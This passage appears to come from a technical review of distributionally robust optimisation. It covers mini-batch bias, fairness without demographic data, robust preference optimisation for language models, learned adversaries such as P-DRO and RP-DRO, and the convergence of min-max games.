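The other advantage is computational. Finding the weights takes a sort for CVaR and a one-dimensional search for KL, so there is no second network to train and no adversary step size to choose. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the worst-case loss is convex too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The software library by Liu and colleagues can therefore solve the KL, chi-squared and CVaR problems exactly for linear and kernel models. With 10,000 examples, its KL version takes 2.25 seconds, compared with 32 seconds without the library's speed-ups. For tree ensembles and neural networks, it offers only approximate methods, in which the adversary's step is still exact but the model's is not.

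### What mini-batches change

Computing the exact weights requires the loss of every training example at every step, which takes too much computation for a large dataset. In practice people draw a small batch, solve the adversary's problem within that batch and take a gradient step with the resulting weights. For CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ and a batch of 50, this means averaging the gradients of the five examples with the highest losses.

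Unlike in ERM, the minibatch estimate is biased. Suppose a tenth of the data has a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, so that CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 1. In a batch of ten, the adversary can pick only the worst example. With probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ the batch contains no example with a loss of 1, so the expected estimate is 0.65. It rises to about 0.88 for a batch of 100 and 0.96 for a batch of 1,000.

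Levy and colleagues trace the bias to the threshold. The true objective uses one threshold for all the data, while the mini-batch version picks the best threshold for each batch separately. Minimising separately can only give a lower value, so the estimate never exceeds the true worst-case loss on average. For batches of size $k$ and losses between 0 and $M$, they prove that the gap for CVaR is at most of order

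$$M\min\Big\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha k}}\Big\}$$

For a chi-squared bound, the gap also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Replacing the bound with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence makes the gap shrink as $1/k$. The two-valued losses above are close to the worst case. When the losses spread out smoothly, the gap shrinks as $1/k$ for every version.

They also give an estimator that removes most of the bias. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It compares the gradient on the whole batch with the average of the gradients on its two halves, and adds the difference, scaled up to make up for how rarely large batches occur. For convex losses, this finds a model within $\epsilon$ of the best CVaR after about $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, regardless of the size of the training set. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

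In their experiments, the simple biased method still worked better. They trained linear classifiers on features from pre-trained networks, for ImageNet and for a set of handwritten digits with a few typed ones mixed in. With batches of 50 or more, the bias was almost always negligible, and the corrected estimator converged more slowly because its gradients varied more. Getting within 2% of the optimum on ImageNet took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full dataset. On the digits, batches of 10 were too small to get within 2%. These problems are convex and only the last layer is trained, so the results show that mini-batches solve the optimisation problem well but don't show that solving it helps a deep network.

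### Fairness without demographic data

The best-known application of these guarantees is to services that do not record who their users are. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a provider that keeps retraining its model on data from its current users. People for whom the model works badly tend to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next round, and the next model may serve it even worse. If $u_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

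$$u_k^{(t+1)}=u_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(L_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

ERM can make such a system unfair even if it starts out fair. In one of their examples, the users in one group want the answer $-1$, those in the other want $+1$, and the model must give everyone the same number. The loss is squared error. If the groups are the same size, ERM answers 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If one group gets slightly larger, the answer moves towards it, and more of the other group leaves. With $\nu(L)=e^{-L}$, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

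Their remedy is to train each round's model against a chi-squared adversary with a divergence bound large enough to cover the smallest group. They prove that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share ever falls below a chosen minimum. They concede that this condition is hard to check in practice, since it depends on how users react to losses. Their bound is also larger than necessary. For a group with share $\alpha$, they allow a divergence of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, in the convention without the factor of one half, which is 81 for a tenth of the users. The weights that turn the whole population into that group never exceed $1/\alpha$, so a bound of $1/\alpha-1$, or 9, would be enough. The guarantee still holds with the larger bound, but it is looser.

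For a fixed threshold $t$, the method minimises the average of $\max(\ell-t,0)^2$. This is an ordinary average over the data, so estimating it from mini-batches introduces no bias. The method then searches for the best $t$.

In a simulation with two groups of equal size and a linear classifier, accuracy for the group that lost users fell quickly after about 300 rounds of ERM in most runs. With DRO it stayed at about 80%. In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, in five mixtures of African-American and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 crowd workers to copy out tweets from one of the two groups using one of the systems. They then used the workers' ratings to simulate how the user base would develop. DRO raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from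 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the other group.

The experiment is encouraging but indirect, because it did not observe users leaving a real service and it grouped workers by the tweets they copied, not by how they write. Workers' written comments also suggested that they liked having slang completed more than common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the loss and what users value. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss minority that the adversary finds may not be the group that has historically faced discrimination. They also note that outliers can look just like a minority group.

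### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which concerns classification. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of the *0-1 loss*: 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Hu and colleagues prove that with this loss a free-weight adversary does not change which model is best. Let $R$ be a model's error rate and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ its worst-case error rate within the bound. For any two models with $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)<1$,

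$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)<R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\iff R(\theta_1)<R(\theta_2)$$

The proof works because there are only two possible losses. By the averaging argument above, the adversary can give all errors one weight $r_1$ and all correct predictions another weight $r_0$ without losing anything. If the error rate is $e$, its problem becomes

$$\max\ e\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,\quad e\,\varphi(r_1)+(1-e)\,\varphi(r_0)\le\kappa,\quad r_0,r_1\ge0$$

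The model affects this problem only through its error rate $e$, and the worst-case error rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. Minimising the worst case therefore means minimising ordinary error, as ERM does. With a KL budget of 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case error rate of about 38%, and 10% becomes about 50%. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, the worst case is ten times the error rate, up to a maximum of 1. Once even the best model has a worst-case error of 1, the objective is the same for all models and cannot be used to choose between them.

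The theorem holds for every model class, and for finite training sets as well as the true distribution, but it requires a free weight for each example. Suppose two Waterbirds classifiers each get 48 of the 4,795 training images wrong. The first misclassifies only waterbirds on land, while the second's errors are spread evenly over the training set. Both have the same worst-case error under every divergence bound, but under a group adversary the first has a worst-case error of 86% and the second about 1%. Choosing hyper-parameters by the worst-case error within a divergence ball therefore amounts to choosing them by average accuracy.

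But nobody trains with the 0-1 loss, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training uses a substitute such as cross-entropy, for which the results of Hu and colleagues are weaker. One theorem assumes an unlimited model class, the true data distribution, a differentiable $\varphi$ and a standard classification loss. The robust solution then predicts the most probable label for each input under the training distribution, as ERM's would. (With some divergences, this may fail on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight.) This result is less damaging to free weights than it sounds, because a classifier that predicts the most probable label for every input also has the lowest possible error under any covariate shift. It would do very well on waterbirds on land, but networks trained on the few thousand images in Waterbirds don't find it.

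Their other theorem covers limited models, including neural networks, as long as the output is a single number. At a stationary point of the robust problem, the weighted gradients of the examples sum to zero. Each weight is a function $r^*(\ell)$ of the loss, so we can define a new loss whose slope is $r^*(\ell)$ times the old slope. The same parameters are then a stationary point of ERM with the new loss, which is steeper where the loss is high.

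The logistic loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. At a temperature of 1, the KL weights are proportional to $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-z}$. Multiplying this by the slope of the logistic loss, $-1/(1+e^{z})$, gives $-e^{-z}$, which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. The robust solution is therefore the ERM solution for the exponential loss, which is the loss behind AdaBoost, a method well known for its sensitivity to mislabelled data.

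Despite this theorem, DRO and ERM are not equivalent. A small model cannot fit all the data, and a steeper loss can lead it to a different compromise that gives better results for a minority. But the theorem means this improvement in error rate is not guaranteed. DRO's guarantee applies to the training loss, so it is useful when that loss itself matters, as in regression or in tasks that need calibrated probabilities.

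Levy and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this reading. On a digit dataset of 60,000 handwritten images and 600 typed ones, DRO lowered the loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, but improved accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, it lowered the log loss of the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

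Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers with a KL budget of 0.5. They compared ERM, free weights and an adversary that could reweight only whole classes or subcategories, and measured the error under the worst reweighting of those classes or subcategories. In twelve comparisons, free weights had a higher ordinary error than ERM every time and a lower worst-case error only twice. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for free weights and 22.5% for the restricted adversary. The test favours the restricted adversary, which trained for this kind of shift. Neither free weights nor ERM has that advantage, so comparing them is more informative.

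### Taking the losses from another model

The steeper-loss theorem applies only when the weights are a function of the current model's loss. Two popular heuristics select examples by a different model's loss, so the theorem does not apply to them.

*Just Train Twice*, which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021, first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a new model from scratch, counting each of these examples $\lambda$ times. If the first model gets 5% of the examples wrong and $\lambda=20$, each of those examples has a normalised weight of about 10.3 and each of the others has 0.51, so the examples it got wrong have just over half of the total weight.

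The first stage stops early, when the model has typically learned the shortcut but has not yet memorised the exceptions, so its errors contain many examples from the rare groups. If it trained until it fitted everything, the error set would be empty. CVaR on a large network has a related problem because it recomputes the weights throughout training, and once the network fits every example, the differences in loss are tiny. The heuristic avoids this by keeping its weights fixed, but it loses any worst-case guarantee because they are no longer the worst weights for the model being trained.

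*Learning from Failure*, by Nam and colleagues (2020), trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that strengthens the gradients of examples it already gets right, which pushes it further towards the shortcut. The second weights each example by

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{first}}}{\ell_{\text{first}}+\ell_{\text{second}}}$$

An example with a loss of 2.0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second gets a weight of 0.8. If the losses are swapped, it gets 0.2. The weight is high for examples that are hard for the shortcut but not for the second network. An example with the same high loss in both networks gets 0.5, whereas CVaR would give it the maximum weight. This helps only while the second network has not fitted the noise. If it memorises a wrong label that the first network cannot fit, the weight of that example also rises.

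### Preference data for language models

Recent work applies divergence bounds to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred one. The loss compares how much the new model $\pi_\theta$ has raised the probability of each answer relative to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a prompt $s$, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$, the preference score is

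$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h_\theta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The worry is that the people who supplied the preferences differ from the people who will use the model, in their language or region for instance, or that preferences change over time.

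*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents KLDPO, which minimises the worst-case loss within a KL ball around the distribution of preference pairs. A companion version uses the Wasserstein distance, which also lets the adversary alter the pairs. KLDPO needs no record of who expressed which preference, unlike the group-robust method of Ramesh and colleagues.

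The DPO loss is a logistic loss with margin $\beta h_\theta$, so the calculation for logistic loss applies to it. With three pairs whose margins are 2, 0 and $-2$, the model ranks the first correctly, is undecided on the second and ranks the third the wrong way round. Their losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. At a temperature of 1, their worst-case weights are 0.30, 0.52 and 2.18, so the wrongly ranked pair counts about seven times as much as the correctly ranked one. The theorem on 0-1 loss also applies. When models are judged by the share of pairs they rank correctly, the worst case within the ball puts them in the same order as the plain average.

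The wrongly ranked pair may come from a person with unusual preferences or from someone who clicked on the wrong answer. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong preference labels and a possible loss of average quality among the limitations of robust DPO. Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 for noisy labels, uses the same exponential with the opposite sign. At a temperature of 1, it would give the three pairs weights of 1.76, 1.00 and 0.24.

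## The case for a learned adversary

Group weights require someone to name the groups, and free weights ignore everything about an example except its loss. Michel and colleagues claim that a trained model can define an uncertainty set between the two. An adversary that must compute its weights from the examples can raise the weight of a whole kind of example that nobody described beforehand.

Earlier work had mostly used uncertainty sets for which the adversary's problem has an exact solution, such as divergence balls or mixtures of a few topics. With a neural network as the adversary, there is no exact solution and both players have to learn by gradient steps, but the designer can choose the adversary's architecture, size and inputs to suit the task. For instance, an adversary that receives only $x$ can produce only covariate shifts, because it gives every label of the same input the same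 weight. In their experiments on real text and images, Michel and colleagues also gave the adversary the label, so it could in principle change the relation between inputs and labels.

### P-DRO: a generative adversary

In P-DRO, their method from 2021, the adversary is a generative model $q_\psi(x,y)$, which gives a probability to every possible example. For text, this is a language model with a label token in front of each sentence, so that it covers the label and the words together. The game is

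$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

One could draw sentences from the adversary and train the classifier on them. Michel and colleagues decided against this because a language model that starts writing nonsense, or puts the wrong labels on its sentences, would then ruin the classifier. They train only on real examples and use the adversary to weight them. The correct weight is $q_\psi/p$, but nobody knows $p$. So they first fit the language model to the training data by maximum likelihood, call the resulting parameters $\psi_0$, and use this model in place of $p$:

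$$r_\psi(x,y)=\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}$$

If the adversary gives a review a probability of $3\times10^{-40}$ and the original model gives it $1\times10^{-40}$, the review has a weight of 3. Errors that the two models share cancel out, so the weight is still 3 if both probabilities are a thousand times too low. The adversary starts as a copy of the original model, so all weights start at 1 and the first training step is an ordinary ERM step.

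Training the adversary is harder. Keeping a large network inside a KL ball would require solving another difficult optimisation problem after each step, so they replace the bound with a penalty of fixed strength $\tau$, a *Lagrangian relaxation*. If one treats the original model as an exact copy of $p$, the adversary then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\psi}\ell_\theta-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)=-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,q^*)+\text{constant},\qquad q^*(x,y)=\frac{p(x,y)\,e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell_\theta/\tau}}$$

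The right-hand side follows from writing the loss as $\tau\log e^{\ell/\tau}$ and combining the logarithms. $q^*$ is the distribution that free weights under a KL bound would produce, with temperature $\tau$. So the P-DRO adversary is trained to match the free-weight solution, and differs from it only to the extent that a language model fails to match it.

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$ directly means averaging over samples from a distribution that is itself changing, and the resulting gradients are very noisy. Michel and colleagues therefore reverse the divergence and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$, which comes down to minimising

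$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\psi)=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y),\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell_\theta/\tau}$$

This is ordinary language-model training in which examples with a high loss count more. The paper calls the reversal a rather crude approximation. The two directions agree if the model can match $q^*$ exactly. If it can't, the original direction lets the adversary concentrate on some of the hard examples, while the reversed one penalises it heavily for leaving any of them out. The game is also no longer zero-sum, since the adversary's loss isn't the negative of the classifier's.

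The normaliser $Z$ is an average over the whole training set, which would take too long to compute at every step, and an estimate of $1/Z$ from a single batch is biased. The method instead uses a running average over the last $k$ batches. If $k is small, these batches may contain none of the rare examples with very large values, which makes the estimate of $Z$ too low. A large $k$ brings in outdated losses from earlier versions of the classifier.

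Most of their experiments use $\tau=0.01$. At this temperature, a difference of 0.1 in the loss changes an example's weight in $q^*$ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Nearly all of the weight in $q^*$ is then on the hardest examples, and a low learning rate probably keeps the adversary from reaching $q^*$. Their measurements on BiasedSST fit this explanation. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.001 left worst-group validation accuracy at 44.7%, while raising it to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 39.7%. Dividing the adversary's learning rate by ten reduced accuracy to 28.6%, and multiplying it by ten reduced accuracy to 25.6%, though these two results varied a lot between runs.

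### Testing the new objective, and a weaker adversary

To check whether these changes matter, Michel and colleagues built a problem small enough to train without them. Its 10,000 points in the plane come from two clouds, one fifty times as common as the other, and each cloud has a different boundary between the classes. The classifier is linear and can't fit both boundaries. The adversary is a round normal distribution of fixed width, so only its centre can change. Under the new objective, the best centre is the average of the points weighted by $e^{\ell/\tau}$.

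| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worse cloud |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Bare game, no constraint | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Game with a KL constraint | 76.6 ± 9.9 | 58.4 ± 9.3 |
| Game with the new objective | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |

The bare game and ERM have almost the same accuracy on the worse cloud, but ERM does well on the common cloud, while the bare game is at chance on both because its training diverged every time. The KL constraint helps on average, but its results vary widely across the ten runs. The new objective gives the best result and varies much less. For the last two methods, the table shows the best of four settings. These results are good evidence that the changes stabilise training, but little evidence about finding groups in real data, since the rare examples here form a single cloud that the adversary can reach just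 by moving its centre.

On BiasedSST, the adversary was a six-layer language model similar to GPT-2, first trained on Wikipedia text. A second experiment used a much weaker adversary, a one-layer LSTM (an older kind of language model), whose perplexity on the data was 227, compared with 49.8 for the larger model. The classifier trained against the LSTM had a higher worst-group accuracy, 43.7% compared with 35.0%.

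Michel and colleagues take this as evidence that importance weights make the method tolerant of poor generative models. It could also mean that a weak model is a better adversary. An LSTM can easily learn that positive reviews beginning with "so," have become more common, but it may not be able to learn much about individual difficult reviews. However, with five runs of each version, the 8.7-point difference is less than two standard errors, so the weaker adversary may not be better.

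### RP-DRO: learning the weights directly

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities. Such models exist for images too, but in early tests Michel and colleagues found them far too slow. Even for text, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, although the classifier needs only one weight per sentence.

Their 2022 method, RP-DRO, therefore trains a network, the adversary, to produce the weight itself. The network's output $f_\psi(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the weight, up to a constant, and any architecture with a numerical output works. In most of their experiments, the adversary has the same architecture as the classifier, and its output for the label $y$ serves as $f_\psi(x,y)$. For the tweets in FDCL18, they use a smaller adversary to save time.

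In a batch of $n$ examples, let $f_i$ be the network's output for example $i$. Each example gets a share $w_i$ of the total weight, and the adversary maximises the weighted loss minus a penalty:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp f_i}{\exp f_1+\cdots+\exp f_n},\qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i-\tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

The shares $w_i$ add up to 1, so the weight as used so far is $r_i=n\,w_i$. The KL divergence from equal weights is $\sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$, which equals $\sum_i w_i\log w_i+\log n$. The penalty therefore differs from this divergence only by the constant $\log n$, which does not affect the gradients.

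One can see how the adversary learns from the derivative of the objective with respect to a single output:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_i}=w_i\Big[(\ell_i-\tau\log w_i)-\sum_j w_j(\ell_j-\tau\log w_j)\Big]$$

Training pushes $f_i$ up if the example's loss, adjusted for its current weight, is above the batch's weighted average, and down if it is below. In a batch with losses of 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and equal starting weights, the push is $+0.36$ for the first example and $-0.12$ for each of the others.

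A free-weight adversary would act on these pushes separately for each example, but the network has to combine them into one change of $\psi$. If the hard example is a waterbird on land and other such images also have high losses, they push $\psi$ in much the same direction and the whole group gains weight. If the hard example looks just like many easy ones, their downward pushes mostly cancel its upward push. This is probably the best argument for a learned adversary, because it explains how the adversary could favour consistent failures over isolated ones without group labels.

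The argument fails if the network is large enough, and trains for long enough, to set each $f_i$ separately. It would then learn $w_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, which are the free weights again. Michel and colleagues raise this problem. They argue that RP-DRO behaves differently because the two networks train simultaneously, with one gradient step each per batch, so the adversary never catches up with the changing classifier. In a toy experiment, robustness fell when they gave the adversary more steps. If they are right, the effective uncertainty set depends on the training schedule as well as the architecture, and no formula describes it.

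The method is simpler to tune than P-DRO. Both networks use the same optimiser and learning rate, which leaves only $\tau$ to choose, and the experiments cover four values between 0.001 and 1. P-DRO requires choosing a learning rate, temperature and window length.

### Keeping the average weight at 1

A generative model's probabilities add up to 1 by construction, but a network that outputs weights needs a separate mechanism to keep their average at 1. Dividing $e^{f_\psi}$ by its average over the whole training set would work, but it would require running the adversary on every example at every step.

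Michel and colleagues compare two cheaper solutions. *Self-normalisation* leaves the weights as they are and subtracts a penalty from the adversary's objective:

$$\beta\Big(\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_\psi(x_i,y_i)\Big)^2$$

Because of the logarithm, average weights of 2 and 0.5 both incur a penalty of $0.48\,\beta$. Choosing $\beta$ is difficult. If it is too small, the total weight drifts. If it is very large, the weights in every batch must average almost exactly 1 whatever examples the batch contains. This is possible only if every weight is close to 1, so training turns into ERM.

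*Batch-level normalisation* divides by the sum over the batch, as in the formula for $w_i$ above. It needs no extra setting, but an example's weight now depends on the other examples in its batch. Suppose the adversary gives 5% of the data, the hard examples, an output of 2 and the rest an output of 0. Over the whole training set, a hard example should have a weight of about 5.6. In a batch of four, it gets 2.8 if it is the only hard example and 1.8 if there are two. About 81% of such batches contain no hard examples, so all four examples get a weight of 1. Only about 4% of batches of 64 contain no hard examples. A typical batch of that size has three, each with a weight of about 5.7, close to the correct value. With a batch size of one, every weight is 1 and training reduces to ERM.

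In Michel and colleagues' measurements on BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy rose with batch size, as expected, from 37.5% with batches of 4 to 38.1% with 8, 41.7% with 16 and 44.2% with 64, then fell to 42.3% with 128. Average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.3% between batches of 4 and 64. Each size had only three runs, and those with 64 and 128 varied by about 7 points, so the differences above 16 don't mean much. These figures should also be compared only with each other, because ERM's worst-group accuracy was 33.0% in this experiment but 2.2% in the main results on the same dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

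Batch-level normalisation did slightly better than the best value of $\beta$. The two methods did equally well when group labels, rather than the paper's own rule, determined the stopping point. So the advantage may come mostly from how normalisation interacts with that rule.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Somebody still has to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Average validation accuracy is a poor guide because it favours models that rely on the shortcut. In one P-DRO experiment on BiasedSST, stopping at the best average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0% in every run.

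Michel and colleagues use the adversaries to select a classifier. They save the classifier and the adversary at regular intervals during training. At the end, they compute each saved classifier's validation loss under the weights of every saved adversary, including the original one with equal weights, and keep the classifier whose highest loss is lowest. They call this rule *Minmax*. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.60 under three adversaries, the first of which has equal weights, and another classifier has losses of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55. The first classifier does better under equal weights, but the rule picks the second because its highest loss is 0.55 rather than 0.90. To compare two settings of the method, they pool the adversaries from both training runs and apply the same rule.

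Training uses a penalty instead of a strict bound, so some saved adversaries may have put nearly all the weight on a handful of validation examples. The rule rejects any adversary whose estimated KL divergence on the validation set is above $\log 10$. This limit still allows an adversary to spread all the weight evenly over any tenth of the data. With unequal weights, it could put about 77% of the total on a group that makes up 2.5% of the data, such as one of the rare groups in BiasedSST. Michel and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment on BiasedSST and found that values from $\log 5$ to $\log 20$ seemed to work.

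Saving fifty classifiers takes a lot of memory, so the version used in practice is greedy. It keeps only the best classifier so far and the current one, and for each past adversary it stores the weights of the validation examples instead of the adversary's network.

The Minmax rule is far better than average accuracy for deciding when to stop training, but it falls short of group labels. In the experiment where average accuracy led to a worst-group validation accuracy of 0%, Minmax reached 25.2% without the threshold, 31.3% with it, and 32.2% in the greedy version. Group labels gave 51.0%. The text gives a window of $k=5$ for this comparison, but the appendix lists the same figures under $k=10$. For $k=5$, the appendix lists 44.7% for the greedy version and 50.4% for group labels, a much smaller gap. For choosing hyper-parameters, the rule gave 35.7%, compared with 31.0% for average accuracy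 and 38.3% for group labels, with standard deviations of 11 points or more.

The gap exists partly because the rule can detect only failures that some saved adversary has found. If no saved adversary raised a group's weight, any classifier can fail on that group without penalty.

For RP-DRO, Michel and colleagues apply the rule to the error rate instead of the training loss, because this worked better in early tests. Under a theorem by Hu and colleagues, this would amount to choosing by average accuracy if the weights were free and adapted to each classifier. The theorem does not apply to saved adversaries, because their weights stay the same whichever examples a classifier gets wrong. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can therefore receive different scores.

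### A second network and a weaker guarantee

Michel and colleagues name the extra computation needed to train a second network as the main drawback of RP-DRO. When both networks have the same architecture, each batch needs two forward and two backward passes, which roughly doubles the computation. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues measured less than 5% extra time for group DRO. Sharing some parameters between the networks might reduce the computation, but Michel and colleagues leave this for later work. The adversary can be discarded after training, so running the finished classifier takes no extra computation.

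A learned adversary also weakens the worst-case guarantee. CVaR is an upper bound on the loss of every subpopulation above a certain size, because the adversary's problem is solved exactly. The loss under a learned adversary is only the highest that training found. The network may be able to express a distribution with a higher loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the model does well on every distribution in the set.

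Training may also never settle. Ideally, it would end at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of parameter settings at which neither player can improve by changing only its own. Even in simple games, the players can fail to reach one. Suppose one player picks $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step multiplies their squared distance from that point by 1.01, so they spiral outwards forever. If they take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium without reaching it. With neural networks, an equilibrium may not even exist. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this and point to generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator in a similar game and often work well regardless.

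Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that some games between neural networks converge. These games are hard to analyse in terms of the networks' parameters but simple in terms of their outputs. The objective must be strongly convex in the first network's outputs and strongly concave in the second's, and the only term that combines the two must be *bilinear*, meaning linear in each network's outputs when the other's stay fixed.

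Their proof carries this simple structure over to the parameters, provided that small changes in the parameters can move the outputs in every direction. They measure this by the smallest singular value of the network's matrix of derivatives. If that value falls to zero during training, the networks can get stuck away from the equilibrium. They show that a sufficiently wide network with random starting parameters begins with a large enough value, and that the parameters move so little before training converges that the value never gets close to zero. With high probability, the distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

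The conditions are strict. Both networks must have a single hidden layer and smooth activation functions, start from normally distributed parameters of limited variance, and be updated alternately. The hidden layer's width must grow with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of input features. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, this means about a billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

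Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention DRO as one of the games that motivate their work, but RP-DRO as published does not meet these conditions. Its networks are deep, they update simultaneously, and its objective multiplies exponential weights by a nonlinear loss, which is not a bilinear term. The update order matters because simultaneous steps can diverge even in games where alternating steps provably converge. The theorem therefore gives less reason to think that games between neural networks are hopeless in general, but it doesn't establish whether a particular run of RP-DRO will converge. It also concerns only the training objective, so even a run that reached the equilibrium could do badly on new data.

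### Comparing samples instead of weighting them

P-DRO and RP-DRO both work by reweighting, so they can't prepare a model for anything that is missing from the training data. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove this restriction by letting the adversary generate new outcomes. Their problem is a little different. Somebody has to make a decision $w$ in a situation $x$, such as how much stock to order, and has a pre-trained generator that produces possible outcomes $Y$, such as tomorrow's demand. The adversary is a second generator, which produces outcomes that would make the decision as costly as possible:

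$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\psi:\ S_\varepsilon(Q_\psi,\,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q_\psi}\,f(w,Y)$$

Here $f$ is the cost, $P_0$ is the original generator's distribution in the current situation, $Q_\psi$ is the adversary's, and $S_\varepsilon$ is the *Sinkhorn divergence*. It comes from optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the lowest cost of moving the probability of one until it matches the other. Let $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ be this cost, with a small term of strength $\varepsilon$ that makes it smooth and easy to compute. Then

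$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$$

The last two terms make the divergence between a distribution and itself zero. Suppose the original generator always predicts a demand of 10 and the adversary always produces 11. The KL divergence is infinite because the original generator gives 11 no probability. The Sinkhorn divergence based on squared distance is 1, and it would be 100 if the adversary produced 20.

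One can estimate the divergence from two sets of samples without knowing any probabilities, so the original generator can be any system that produces samples. It can even be a proprietary system or an image-style generator whose probabilities nobody can compute. P-DRO, by contrast, needs exact probabilities. The adversary also adjusts the strength of its penalty during training, raising it when the divergence exceeds $\rho$ and lowering it otherwise. P-DRO and RP-DRO keep that strength fixed, so the size of their uncertainty set isn't known in advance.

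Zhang and colleagues prove that the radius limits how much the adversary can change the expected cost. If the cost changes by at most $L$ for each unit by which the outcome moves, and the algorithm compares sets of $M$ samples, then no permitted adversary changes the average cost by more than

$$L\sqrt{\rho+\varepsilon\log M}$$

Their convergence theorem is weaker. It assumes that the cost is convex in the decision and that the adversary finds its exact maximum every time, though gradient steps on a neural network don't ensure such a maximum. Even then, the error can remain as large as twice the expression above, however long the algorithm runs. The bound on the adversary's effect already implies the same limit for a decision that ignores the adversary, so the theorem does not show that the robust decision is better.

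The experiments are stronger evidence. In a simulated ordering problem with rare surges in demand, the method reduced the extra cost relative to the best possible decision from 22.6 to 9.0 when surges could occur. Reweighting the original generator's samples within a KL ball raised it to 26.6. On real retail data, the method lowered average cost by only 2.2% compared with using no robustness.

In another experiment, a robot had to cross a space among pedestrians whose paths came from SocialGAN, a pre-trained generator. Over 200 tasks, the robot collided 22 times when it used the generator's predictions unchanged, 14 times with KL reweighting and 11 times with the new method. A third adversary could move the predicted paths freely within a transport distance, without using a generator. With this adversary, the robot collided 34 times and reached its goal in only 142 tasks, compared with 195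 for the new method. The difference between 11 and 14 collisions is too small to prove much. The failure of the free adversary is better evidence for learned adversaries, since it had a similar kind of budget and lacked only the learned restriction on what pedestrians plausibly do.

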